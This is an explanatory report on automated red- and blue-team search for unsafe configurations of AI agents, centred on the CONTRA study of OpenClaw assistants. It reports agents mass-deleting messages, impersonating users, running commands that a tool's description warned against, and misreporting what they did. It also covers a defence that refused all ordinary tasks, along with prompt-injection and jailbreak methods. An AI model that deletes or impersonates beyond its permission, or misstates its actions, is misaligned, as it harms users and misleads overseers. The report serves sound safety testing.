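# Red-team and blue-team roles in automated search for vulnerable AI system configurations

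## What the red and blue sides do, and what a configuration is

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it on behalf of the people responsible for it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to find harmful behaviour before the public or criminals do. Early red-teaming mostly involved people typing awkward questions into a chatbot. Programs now generate much of the input, and many of the systems tested are now agents, which are language models that call software tools, take in the results and continue until the task is complete. They can send email, move files or start work on a schedule with nobody watching.

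An agent's safety depends only partly on its model. The same model may be harmless when it can only read a calendar but do real damage once it can also delete messages without asking. Many settings affect safety, and they interact. Ten yes-or-no settings allow 1,024 combinations, even before counting differences in the written instructions. People cannot try them all by hand, so there is interest in automating both the search for combinations that fail and their repair.

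### Red, blue and purple teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators probe classified systems as an intruder might.

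*Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual security meanings. A red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. A blue team defends the organisation's systems against these mock attackers, typically over a significant period and under rules enforced by a neutral "white team". Some people also use "blue team" for a group that examines a network and recommends repairs, often before any red team arrives. Work on AI systems is closer to this less familiar use.

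The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers security tests at large financial firms, defines purple teaming as testing in which the testers and the blue team collaborate. The blue team does not know about the test while it is running, because staff who knew would be more alert than usual. The two sides therefore work together mainly at the end, when they replay the attack and explore scenarios that the testers could not complete. An automated blue side has no staff who must be kept unaware of the test, so collaboration can start much earlier. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to this kind of early collaboration for AI agents, in which a program finds attacks and the developer trains the agent on them before releasing it.

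For AI systems, the red side is the people or programs that look for ways to make the system fail, and the blue side is those that change the system so that it fails less. Purple-teaming runs both as one process, in which the blue side uses the red side's findings to repair the system.

AI developers adopted the vocabulary fairly late. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company began using outside experts in early 2022 to test the image generator DALL·E 2, mostly by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the job in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes an early public dataset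 of 38,961 red-team attacks.

A 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). The order's examples of flaws include unforeseen system behaviour as well as misuse, so the definition covers failures that no attacker causes.

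Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming, which in security meant questioning a whole plan, has narrowed in AI to a hunt for flaws in individual models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues that AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also considered the non-AI parts of a system. A search over configurations only partly addresses these criticisms, because it covers the software around the model but not the organisation that decided to build the system.

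### An office assistant and its settings

Ahmad and colleagues separate an AI model, the component that comes out of training, from an AI system, which joins one or more models to data inputs, software, hardware and interfaces. A configuration is everything that someone can set around the model without retraining it. It includes:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of any conversation;
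- tools, and the permissions that limit their use;
- memory files, persona files and installed skills;
- filters on what goes in and comes out;
- sampling settings, which govern how random the model's choice of words is;
- the links between agents, where several work together.

The target system is the model together with the configuration under test.

Take an office assistant that a software company sells to small firms. It runs on a model from a large AI developer. It can read, send and delete email and edit a calendar. It keeps a memory file of facts about the employee it works for and has a list of scheduled tasks, such as going through the inbox at seven each morning. A permissions setting determines whether it must ask before sending or deleting anything.

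Real products look much like this. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studies agents modelled on OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose behaviour depends on a handful of editable text files. One file holds general working rules. Others hold the assistant's name and persona, its values, notes about the user, long-term memory and hints about particular tools. A "heartbeat" file lists tasks that the agent checks at regular intervals without a prompt from the user. Users can also install skills, which are files that explain when and how to use an outside service and may include executable code.

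The people around the assistant differ in what they can access. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the developer from operators, who build on its models, and from end users. In the example, the software company is the operator and the employee is the user. An outsider is anyone else whose text reaches the assistant, such as someone who emails the employee.

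| Part of the assistant | Operator | User | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, filters, sampling settings | Writes and sets them | Cannot change them | Cannot change them |
| Tools and permissions | Chooses the tools and sets the outer limits | Switches tools on or off within those limits | Cannot change them |
| Memory file | Sets what the assistant may record | Edits it, or asks the assistant to | Only indirectly, if the assistant saves text from a message |
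| Scheduled tasks | Supplies the defaults | Adds and edits tasks | Only indirectly, by diverting the assistant |
| Installed skills | Decides which sources to allow | Installs them | May write a skill that the user then installs |
| Incoming email and invitations (data, not configuration) | May filter them | Chooses what to forward or open | Writes them |

This division is specific to the example. Someone who runs an assistant on a home computer may be both operator and user, and can then edit every file. The indirect routes in the outsider's column are also a practical concern. Nöther and colleagues cite earlier work on a self-replicating attack that poisons an agent's internal files.

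### Inputs, configurations and weights

The simplest thing for a search to vary is the input. The red side changes what goes into the system, such as the user's message or an email in the inbox, and leaves the system itself unchanged. Perez and colleagues worked this way, varying the questions they put to a chatbot. Most red sides do the same, because an attacker can seldom change anything else.

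Both sides may change the configuration, but for opposite reasons. A red side rewrites the persona file or adds a scheduled task to see whether the assistant then does harm. A blue side tightens a permission or rewrites the system prompt to stop the harm. Nöther and colleagues ran a red-side search from a fresh OpenClaw installation, changing one file at a time and keeping the skill under test fixed. The red side in such a search represents an ordinary user personalising a product, so there doesn't have to be an attacker.

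The blue side is usually the one that changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In adversarial training, which He and colleagues use, the developer updates the weights on attacks that the red side has found, so that the model learns to resist them. Attackers can sometimes change the weights too. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists "model control" among the capabilities an attacker may have. If a developer publishes the weights, or offers a public service for fine-tuning (further training on new examples), an attacker can use that control to remove a model's refusals. A red side may also train its own attacker model, but this doesn't change the target's weights.

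An input can change the configuration. Suppose an email leads the office assistant to save a false note about a supplier. The email is an input, but the saved note becomes part of the configuration and will affect later tasks unrelated to the email. Testers of an agent with memory therefore have to state when they treat the configuration as fixed. Otherwise, two teams may count the same failure differently.

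### Failures with and without an attacker

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST classes it as a direct attack because the attacker is the system's primary user. For example, an employee who coaxes the office assistant into writing a fraudulent letter to a customer has jailbroken it. The assistant should refuse such requests, though training it to do so may not be easy.

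In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and these divert the agent from the user's task. In one of NIST's examples, an assistant inside an email program forwards messages to an inbox that the attacker controls. The user asked for nothing improper and is often the victim. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data in the same channel, and compares it to the decades-old flaw that lets intruders insert commands into a database query.

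An agent that encounters a planted instruction should ignore it and still use the rest of the data, rather than refuse the task. He and colleagues point out that the poisoned message usually appears alongside legitimate data that the agent needs. An assistant that stops work at the first suspicious email blocks the attack but leaves the employee's task undone.

The remaining kind of failure involves no attacker. Nöther and colleagues looked for harmful actions that follow from benign configurations. They counted a configuration as benign only if it contained neither a request for the harmful action nor manipulative tactics such as hidden instructions. In their simulations, agents sometimes read a vague instruction in the most extreme way and deleted files or messages in bulk. Unclear instructions also led an agent to write to the wrong person and then make matters worse by sending many follow-up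 emails. Scheduled tasks were riskier than direct requests because an agent working from its heartbeat file seldom asked the user for confirmation. The office assistant could do the same with a morning task to keep the inbox tidy.

The right repair depends on which kind of failure a team has found. A filter that catches planted instructions in incoming mail won't help when the failure comes from the employee's own tidy-up task. More training in refusing harmful requests won't help either, because nobody made a harmful request.

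A threat model records these assumptions by stating what the attacker controls, knows and wants. In NIST's terms, a jailbreaker needs only "query access", the ability to send the system messages, while indirect prompt injection needs "resource control", the ability to alter something the system will read. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has everything including the weights, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing about the internals. Goals include stealing private data, corrupting the system's work, putting it out of service and getting forbidden output from it.

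The threat model that He and colleagues adopt is demanding. Their attacker knows the agent's architecture, input format and defence, and can query the agent repeatedly and observe the results. The attacker can plant text in the data the agent retrieves but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task or the weights. A threat model for the office assistant might be much shorter, describing only a stranger who can send email, knows which product the firm uses, and wants copies of its contracts. A search for failures that involve no attacker instead needs a statement of which settings an ordinary user could plausibly choose.

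### The loop from specification to retest

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common core of automated red-teaming systems as a cycle. One model generates an attack, the target responds, an evaluator assesses the exchange, and the generator uses that assessment to adapt the attack. Adding a specification before the cycle and a blue side after it gives five steps.

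1. Specify. The team writes down what may vary, what the attacker (if there is one) can do, and what counts as a failure. For the office assistant, the persona and the scheduled tasks might vary while the system prompt stays fixed, and any deletion without the employee's consent might count as a failure.
2. Search. A program proposes a configuration or an attack and runs the assistant on it, preferably with simulated mail in place of a real inbox. It stores what it has tried and draws on the more promising attempts for its next proposal.
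3. Judge. A model or a fixed rule decides whether the run was a failure, and often how close it came. That score returns to the search, so searching and judging alternate many times before anyone repairs anything.
4. Repair. The blue side changes the configuration or the weights. If a tidy-up task has led to mass deletion, it might make the assistant ask before deleting more than a few messages.
5. Retest. The team repeats the runs that failed and also gives the assistant ordinary work, because an assistant that asks permission for everything is safe and useless.

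Majumdar and colleagues argue that organisations should track what red-teaming finds, rank it by risk, fix it, and then verify that the fix has not caused new problems; otherwise the exercise is merely "performative". The red side also has to search the repaired system, because a repair produces a new configuration that it has not yet tested. For example, the new confirmation rule may stop the deletions during office hours but not at seven in the morning, if the scheduled task runs under a different permission.

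## Specifying the search: what may vary, what counts as failure, how it is scored

Before running a search, the team has to decide what the program may change, and this decision also determines what the findings mean. If a search on the office assistant varies only the persona file and the scheduled tasks, an employee could have caused every failure it finds. If it may also rewrite the system prompt, some failures will be ones only the software company could cause or repair.

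The software around a model is worth searching because it has a sizable effect on attack success and a developer can change it without retraining the model. *OpenART* (2026) attacked 75 pairings of an agent program with a language model. It attributes 73.6% of the variation in attack success to the model and 25.2% to the agent program.

### What may change and what may not

The rules for the red side have to exclude changes that make failure trivial. A search could get an assistant to empty an inbox by writing "empty the inbox" in its task list, but this would show only that the assistant follows instructions. For this reason, Nöther and colleagues required configurations in *CONTRA* to be benign. They also prevented the search from changing the tools directly and began each search with a task unrelated to the harmful action. The program that proposed the changes did not always keep them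 benign. A separate judge rated 8.2% of the successful configurations malicious, so a team has to check for violations after the search as well as state the rule beforehand.

A blue side can also get a good score without making anything safer, for instance by recognising the test. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a blue program rewrite the whole "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and data, but keeps the model, tasks, tools and scoring fixed. Each candidate harness runs in a sealed process with no network access. In some runs, an automatic check also rejects any harness that names the test or copies its attack text. The red program has much less freedom, since it can write only where the test already lets outsiders put text.

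The attacker's powers need a limit too. In *MaMa*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) study teams of agents and let the attacker completely overwrite one agent's instructions, but not change the tools or the links between agents. They argue that a system which survives this will probably survive weaker attackers. But preparing for a very strong attacker can lower a system's quality. When they designed a personal assistant to withstand three corrupted agents instead of one, its quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5 on a five-point scale, while its safety rose only from 4.0 to 4.2.

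### Real or simulated tools

An assistant under test will eventually delete or send something, so the team must decide whether to give it real or simulated tools. *CONTRA* simulated them with either short programs or language models that imitated a tool's output. Nöther and colleagues considered running real tools inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, but many skills need outside services or physical hardware, and a container can't recall an email once it has been sent.

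Live services also complicate measurement. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, points out that a search tool may return different results on different days, so two agents tested at different times may not face the same test. Simulation is also faster. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the simulator ToolEmu takes about 15 minutes, while real isolated environments take about eight hours. But when people reviewed the failures ToolEmu found, they considered only 68.8% of them real risks.

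Simulators can miss failures too. *GitInject* (2026) tests agents that review and repair code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. Six of its ten tasks depend on things that exist only on the real system, such as an access token left in a settings file. A simulator without the token cannot show the agent leaking it. In two other tasks, barriers on the real system block the attack, and a simulator without them could wrongly report that the attack succeeds.

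Simulating the model is riskier still. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) compared a rule-based stand-in for an AI security analyst with a real model, GPT-4o-mini, under 48 conditions. The correlation between their results ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, depending on the task. For attacks that simply order the model to ignore its instructions, the stand-in predicted a 92% success rate, but the rate against the real model was 0%. The stand-in was calibrated on older studies, in which such orders were strong attacks.

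There are several compromises. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) provides more than 50 working replicas of software environments, which testers can reset to any starting state. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a real operating system and restores it before and after each test, so that damage from one test cannot affect the next. *AJAR* (2026) varies the approach by tool. Harmless tools may return real results, while dangerous tools are decoys that record the attempted action without carrying it out.

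For the office assistant, a sensible plan would be to search broadly with simulated tools and then repeat each finding on a private mail server full of invented messages. Repeating the findings removes false alarms but doesn't uncover failures that the simulator could not produce, so some of the search should run on that server from the start.

### How hard each side may try

*CONTRA* allowed 25 rounds of five candidates, up to 125 configurations in total, and stopped at the first success. *MaMa* allowed 25 attacks on each proposed system because Nöther and colleagues found that further attempts rarely produced stronger attacks and cost much more.

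Blue needs a limit on how much computation its configuration may use. Otherwise it could make the assistant safer by having a model check every step ten times, and the score would not reflect the extra computation. Wang and colleagues allow 16 model calls per task, including any that blue adds for planning or checking.

The number of tries red gets changes what an attack success rate means. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single try. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

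They then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each. With highly random sampling, 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the replies.

A team should therefore choose the number of tries to fit the threat model, and report it. A stranger who can email the assistant every day should be allowed more tries than one who gets a single chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites earlier work by Feng and colleagues, who consider success over many tries the more faithful measure of operational risk.

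### What counts as a failure

Suppose the office assistant says it will delete a folder, tries to, and is blocked by a permission setting. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates what an agent says from the violations it attempts and the effects it causes. It tests agents in a simulated financial system with fixed rules, so a program can check the outcome without judging how harmful a text is. A blocked attempt is still useful to know about, because another customer may not have the same permission setting switched on.

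An agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents verbally refused a dangerous request they had already carried out, and others claimed to have complied when nothing had changed. *LITMUS* therefore inspects the computer after each conversation and, where this evidence conflicts with the agent's account, scores the run by the evidence. It excludes runs with unclear evidence from the success rate, and any team that does this should report how many runs it excluded.

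Whether an action counts as a failure can also depend on consent. *CONTRA* includes a simulated user who can approve or refuse an action. When Nöther and colleagues asked their judge only whether the action had happened, it also counted actions the user had explicitly authorised as failures. They added a safety rating from 1 to 5 and counted a failure only if the action happened and the rating was 3 or lower.

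The written definition also has to match what the team cares about. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from an earlier study. Answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, however accurate the judge is.

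### The objective

A low failure rate can also come from incompetence. In *OpenART*, the coding agent Aider completed the fewest ordinary tasks with every model, so its attack results need reading with that in mind. The objective must therefore count useful work as well as safety. In general form, blue looks for the configuration *c* that maximises

q(c) + w · min over *a* of s(c, a)

where q(c) is the quality of the system's ordinary work when nobody attacks it, s(c, a) is its safety under attack *a*, and the weight *w* says how much quality a unit of safety is worth. The minimum means that only red's strongest attack counts. *MaMa* uses this objective with *w* set to 1.

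Blue moves first because a released configuration stays in place while attackers study it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower picks the best reply. If red had to commit first, blue would only need to withstand one known attack. Blue's score would then be at least as high, but it would be misleading for a product that strangers can probe for months.

Three invented configurations show how the objective behaves. A produces excellent work but has one serious weakness. B produces slightly worse work and is moderately safe against everything. C refuses nearly every request. The last four columns give the sum of quality and weighted safety.

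| | Quality | Safety under attacks 1, 2, 3 | Average safety, w = 1 | Worst case, w = 1 | Worst case, attack 3 missed, w = 1 | Worst case, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | **1.63** | 1.20 | **1.85** | 1.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 | 1.48 | **1.45** | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | **3.10** |

Average safety selects A, because its two good results outweigh the bad one. But an attacker who can choose will use the third attack every time, so the average will not reflect A's safety for long. Worst-case safety selects B. The average makes more sense when there is no attacker. If the three columns stood for ordinary users' settings, a team might weight each score by how many people use that setting, though it may still want a firm limit on irreversible harm.

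If red never finds the third attack, A wins again, with an apparent total of 1.85 when its true total is 1.20. In practice, the formula's "strongest attack" is only the strongest one red has found. A weak red side therefore makes blue choose the wrong configuration, with a higher apparent score than the right one would have had.

With *w* = 3, C scores best. B scores best only for weights between about 0.29 and 2, and above that a system that does almost nothing comes out ahead. Wang and colleagues observed such a system when they ran a published defence called CaMeL on their test with GPT-4o-mini. None of 560 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed none of 60 ordinary tasks. Some tasks in that test legitimately require the agent to follow instructions from outside, which may be why such a strict defence did so badly.

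A quality floor can exclude C. Wang and colleagues build only on harnesses that keep at least 80% of the initial system's successes on each measure of useful work. If A were the initial system in the example, the floor would be 0.72, which would rule out C. B would beat A on worst-case safety without anyone having to choose a weight.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises because some do not win at any weight, as Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe in *Harmony Harness*. Suppose B were replaced by D, with quality 0.50 and worst-case safety 0.60. D beats A only if *w* is above 1.33 and beats C only if *w* is below 1, so it never wins, even though many teams would prefer it to both.

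Yu and colleagues instead keep several candidates that strike different balances between their two goals, working code and resistance to attack. At the end, they choose the candidate for which the lower of its two scores is highest, which here would be D. In their coding tests, the two goals often improved together, so this defect may matter less in practice than in theory.

### Graded scores and yes/no scores

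A yes-or-no definition of failure is a poor guide for a search. If failures are rare, almost every early candidate scores "no", so the search has no basis for choosing which ones to build on and in effect picks configurations at random. If one configuration in 500 fails, 125 random picks have only a 22% chance of finding a failure.

A graded score measures how close a run came to the harmful action. An assistant that selected 300 messages for deletion and then asked for permission came closer than one that only read the inbox, so its configuration is the better starting point for the next attempt. *CONTRA* multiplies the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "the harmful action happened" by the safety rating from 1 to 5. The logarithm is never above zero, so scores near zero are the most promising. A run with a probability of 0.5 and a rating of 2 scores about −1.4, while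 one with a probability of 0.01 and a rating of 5 scores about −23.

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) also uses the judge's probability to guide the design of attack programs. In an earlier version, the programs could not consult the target or the judge, and the best new design succeeded on 2% of requests. This is only weak evidence for the value of feedback, because that version also used a much weaker model as the designer.

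A graded score can rate a run highly even when it is not a failure. Under *CONTRA*'s formula, a deletion that the user authorised might have a probability of 0.99 and a rating of 5, which gives a score of about −0.05, close to the best possible. The search may then drift towards users who approve everything. It is safer to use the graded score only to choose what to try next, and to apply the yes/no definition of failure before reporting a finding.

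### When the judge is wrong

Most of these scores come from a judge model, and researchers check judges by having people label some of the same runs. In *CONTRA*, Nöther and colleagues checked 100 runs that the judge had called failures and 100 that it had not, and found three errors, an accuracy of 98.5%. For *MaMa*, they labelled 50 runs and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.88 for the safety judge and 0.80 for the quality judge. Yuan and colleagues had five people label 200 replies, and their judge matched the majority view 88.5% of the time.

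Overall accuracy can hide the kind of error that matters most. The detailed figures from Yuan and colleagues imply that people considered 52 of the 200 replies harmless, and that the judge counted 13 of these as successful attacks, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce false findings in a long search. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe runs, the chance of at least one false finding in 125 independent safe runs is 1 − 0.995¹²⁵, or 47%. A search that stops at the first flagged run would then report a weakness that doesn't exist. Real attempts are not independent, which may make the problem worse. A search builds on whatever scored well, so after one candidate is wrongly flagged, it will generate more like it.

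*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that this happens. People agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies to jailbreak attempts that it had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. One attack method generates many replies and keeps the one that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the methods, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

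These results probably understate how accurate judges are in general. People labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The targets were also fairly small models that produced text, and it is harder to verify that an essay is dangerous than that an inbox is empty. But a red side reports flagged runs, so the sample resembles the findings that a team would have to sort through.

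Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges' verdicts correlate only moderately, and warns against treating the success rate from any single judge as the truth. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges are sometimes wrong even when they agree almost unanimously. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. They also multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that people confirm. For the office assistant, the simplest protection is for a person to read every flagged run before anyone starts on a repair. There should be few enough flagged runs to make this practical, and the mail server's log can confirm whether a message was deleted.

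The worst-case objective makes judge error harder to notice, because picking the lowest of many noisy scores gives a low number even when no attack has worked. *MaMa* allows for this when comparing systems with and without an attacker by taking the five least safe of 25 runs in each case, so that the selection affects both equally. Blue's search has the opposite bias, since it keeps the configurations that the judge overrates.

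A repair can also change how often the judge errs. If α is the true rate of failure, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates are 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe runs on one system, against 76% and 16% on the other.

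If those two systems were the office assistant before and after a repair that only made its replies more apologetic, the team would see the reported failure rate fall by almost a quarter even though nothing had improved. To rule this out, the team has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on both versions. It can then correct each reported rate by subtracting that version's FPR and dividing by its TPR minus FPR, which gives 0.50 both times.

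## Searching for configurations that fail without an attacker

An employee might reasonably tell an AI office assistant to show more initiative and later add a weekly tidy-up to its task list. Reading the two settings won't reveal whether together they lead to lost mail, so someone has to run the assistant with them and with many other plausible combinations. *CONTRA*, which Nöther and colleagues published in July 2026, automates that work. It takes one skill and one harmful action, such as deleting a team's messages, and searches for harmless-looking configuration files that lead the agent to take that action.

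### From a fresh installation to a failing one

*CONTRA* starts with the seven standard files of a fresh OpenClaw installation and can edit any of them, as well as the user's task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, explains that the program inserts such files into the model's context on every turn, so any edit affects everything the agent does next.

Each round begins with a configuration from the archive. A language model called the orchestrator reads the configuration's files and the target action, reasons about how an agent configured this way might come to do harm, and outlines five changes, each to a single file. A separate model edits each file. The editor of the persona file, for example, receives the current text, the requested change, and instructions to leave everything else alone. Nöther and colleagues request five proposals at once because the orchestrator's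 proposals were otherwise too similar, even with highly random sampling.

The orchestrator's instructions require configurations to be benign. A change should resemble text from a real deployment, and it may not override existing defences or give the agent an evil persona. However, a scheduled task or a user's request may hint at the action, which gives the orchestrator a lot of freedom.

Another model writes the simulated tools from the skill's documentation. It rewrites them whenever the task or the schedule changes, so that the agent can still do the work. For example, if the task is to delete a particular email, the simulated inbox has to contain that email. The agent normally works for a simulated user, who responds in the character described in the user file. If the search has edited the scheduled tasks, the agent instead receives the routine prompt that wakes it at intervals, and it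 can still choose to message the user.

A judge model reads the whole run, including the agent's reasoning. It is instructed to treat the user's opening request as permission for whatever that request reasonably involves, so it does not penalize the agent for not asking again. If the run counts as a failure, the search returns the configuration. Otherwise, the search archives the configuration with its graded score and may use it as the starting point for a later round. The search runs for at most 25 rounds.

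### Choosing which configuration to build on

A search that always built on its best candidate could spend all 25 rounds refining an idea that was never going to work. One that chose at random would waste what it had learned. *CONTRA* mixes the two. If the archive holds n configurations with scores h, the chance of picking configuration i is

λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(γ(hᵢ − h_max)) / Σⱼ exp(γ(hⱼ − h_max))

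where h_max is the best score so far, λ is 0.2 and γ is 0.4.

Suppose the archive holds three configurations with scores of −1, −4 and −10. The gaps from the best score are 0, −3 and −9. Multiplying these by 0.4 and taking exponentials gives weights of 1, 0.301 and 0.027. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.328, gives shares of 75.3%, 22.7% and 2.1%. The rule then takes 80% of each share and adds a third of the remaining 20%, or 6.7 percentage points. The final chances are about 67%, 25% and 8%.

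The parameter λ is the share of picks that ignore the scores. At λ = 0.2, about five of the 25 rounds start from a configuration chosen at random. γ controls how strongly the other picks favour high scores. The table shows how the same three chances change with λ and γ.

| λ | γ | Score −1 | Score −4 | Score −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
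| 0.2 | 0.1 | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | any | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The rule comes from *AFlow* (2024), which searches for effective ways of chaining model calls and uses the same two values. *HierFlow* (2026), a later search of the same kind, raises λ to 0.3 to explore more. Copying the values from one search to another is risky because the effect of γ depends on the scale of the scores. *CONTRA*'s scores can fall below −20. If they ran from 0 to 1, a γ of 0.4 would give the worst candidate two-thirds of the best one's weight, and the search would barely distinguish between them.

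A larger archive can also lower the best configuration's chance of selection. After 12 rounds, *CONTRA* stores 61 configurations. If one scores −1 and the other 60 score −10, the best one has only a 31% chance of selection, because the small weights of the others add up. *AFlow* limits this effect by choosing only among its top few candidates and the starting point. A team with a small budget might do the same.

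### What the search found

Nöther and colleagues ran *CONTRA* on the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public repository for OpenClaw. A language model, Gemma4-31b, generated two to five harmful actions for each skill and rated their severity from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped the mildest, which left 1,590 target actions. For 39.2% of these, the search found a configuration that produced the action, after eight rounds on average. At least one failure was found for 75.1% of the skills.

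The second percentage is higher mainly because each skill had several chances to fail. With 3.4 actions per skill and a 39.2% success rate on each, it would have been about 81% if the results were independent. Failures therefore cluster only slightly in particular skills. Skills for media, automation and the web failed most often, and those for commerce and communication failed least often.

Combinations of settings mattered more than any single one. Changing one file was enough for only 8.3% of the target actions. Success rose sharply with two or three files and hardly at all after that. A tester who varied one file at a time would have found about a fifth of the failures. The true figure for single files may be somewhat higher, since the search tends to build on candidates it has already changed and so rarely tries changing only one file.

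Most failures involved scheduled tasks, during which the agent seldom asks for confirmation: 68.7% of the successful configurations included a change to the heartbeat file. Users may not notice a failure afterwards either. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that, by default, the chat window shows neither the prompt that starts a background run nor the tool calls that follow.

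To see whether the problem was specific to Gemma, Nöther and colleagues repeated the search with four other models running the assistant, on 25 skills and 77 actions.

| Model running the assistant | Actions elicited | Skills with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 32.5% | 72% |
| Gemma4-31b | 39.0% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 45.5% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 46.8% | 72% |
| Ministral-3-14b | 75.3% | 92% |

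With 77 actions, each success rate is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so only Ministral's rate clearly differs from the others. All five models are fairly small and have public weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models. Gemma also served as the red team and the judge throughout, and it had written the list of harmful actions, so a harm it doesn't recognise would be missing at every stage.

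*CONTRA* shows that a plausible bad configuration exists, but these percentages don't measure the chance that a user's assistant will misbehave. The orchestrator made up to 125 attempts to steer towards a harmful action specified in advance, which no ordinary user does. Estimating how common bad configurations are would take a sample of the files people really use.

### Why the agents failed, and the Slack case

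Agents tended to take vague instructions to extremes and compound their own mistakes. When a user's instruction conflicted with a safety procedure in the skill, they also tended to follow the instruction without mentioning the conflict. In one run, a tool's description warned against a command and gave a safer alternative, but the agent retrieved the warning and ran the command anyway.

With the skill for Slack, a workplace messaging service, seven of eight target actions succeeded, including mass deletion of messages, which had the top severity rating. The search achieved the mass deletion by changing two files. It added a principle to the values file that presented tidying up as one of the agent's core skills and discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation. It then added to the scheduled tasks a recurring Slack clean-up that referred to the principle by name. Either change alone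 might not have been enough.

Whether the Slack clean-up counts as a failure without explicit instruction is debatable. An employee who wrote both passages would at least expect some messages to disappear. The separate judge that rated 91.8% of the successful configurations benign looked only for direct requests and manipulative tactics. It rated none of the successful configurations for top-severity actions as malicious, so the Slack clean-up evidently passed. A stricter reviewer would probably have rated fewer configurations benign. The practical danger remains, since a busy user might well write "stop asking me about everything".

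In another Slack case, the agent impersonated a user in public channels after only two rounds, with no configuration changes. The weakness either was already present in the fresh installation or came from the wording of the task. A team should therefore first run the unmodified system several times on each target action, and attribute a failure to the configuration only if the unmodified system doesn't show it.

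The calendar skill, by contrast, resisted both attacks that the search tried. But in those runs the search never changed the values file or the schedule, the two files that led to the Slack deletions. The skill may be safer, or the search may have missed the edits that would have made it fail.

### Scanning files and running agents

ClawHub already scans the skills it distributes, so Nöther and colleagues compared those scans with *CONTRA* on the 100 most downloaded skills. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had flagged 15% of them, and a scan in which a language model reads the skill file had flagged 38%. *CONTRA* produced a harmful action with 80% of the skills.

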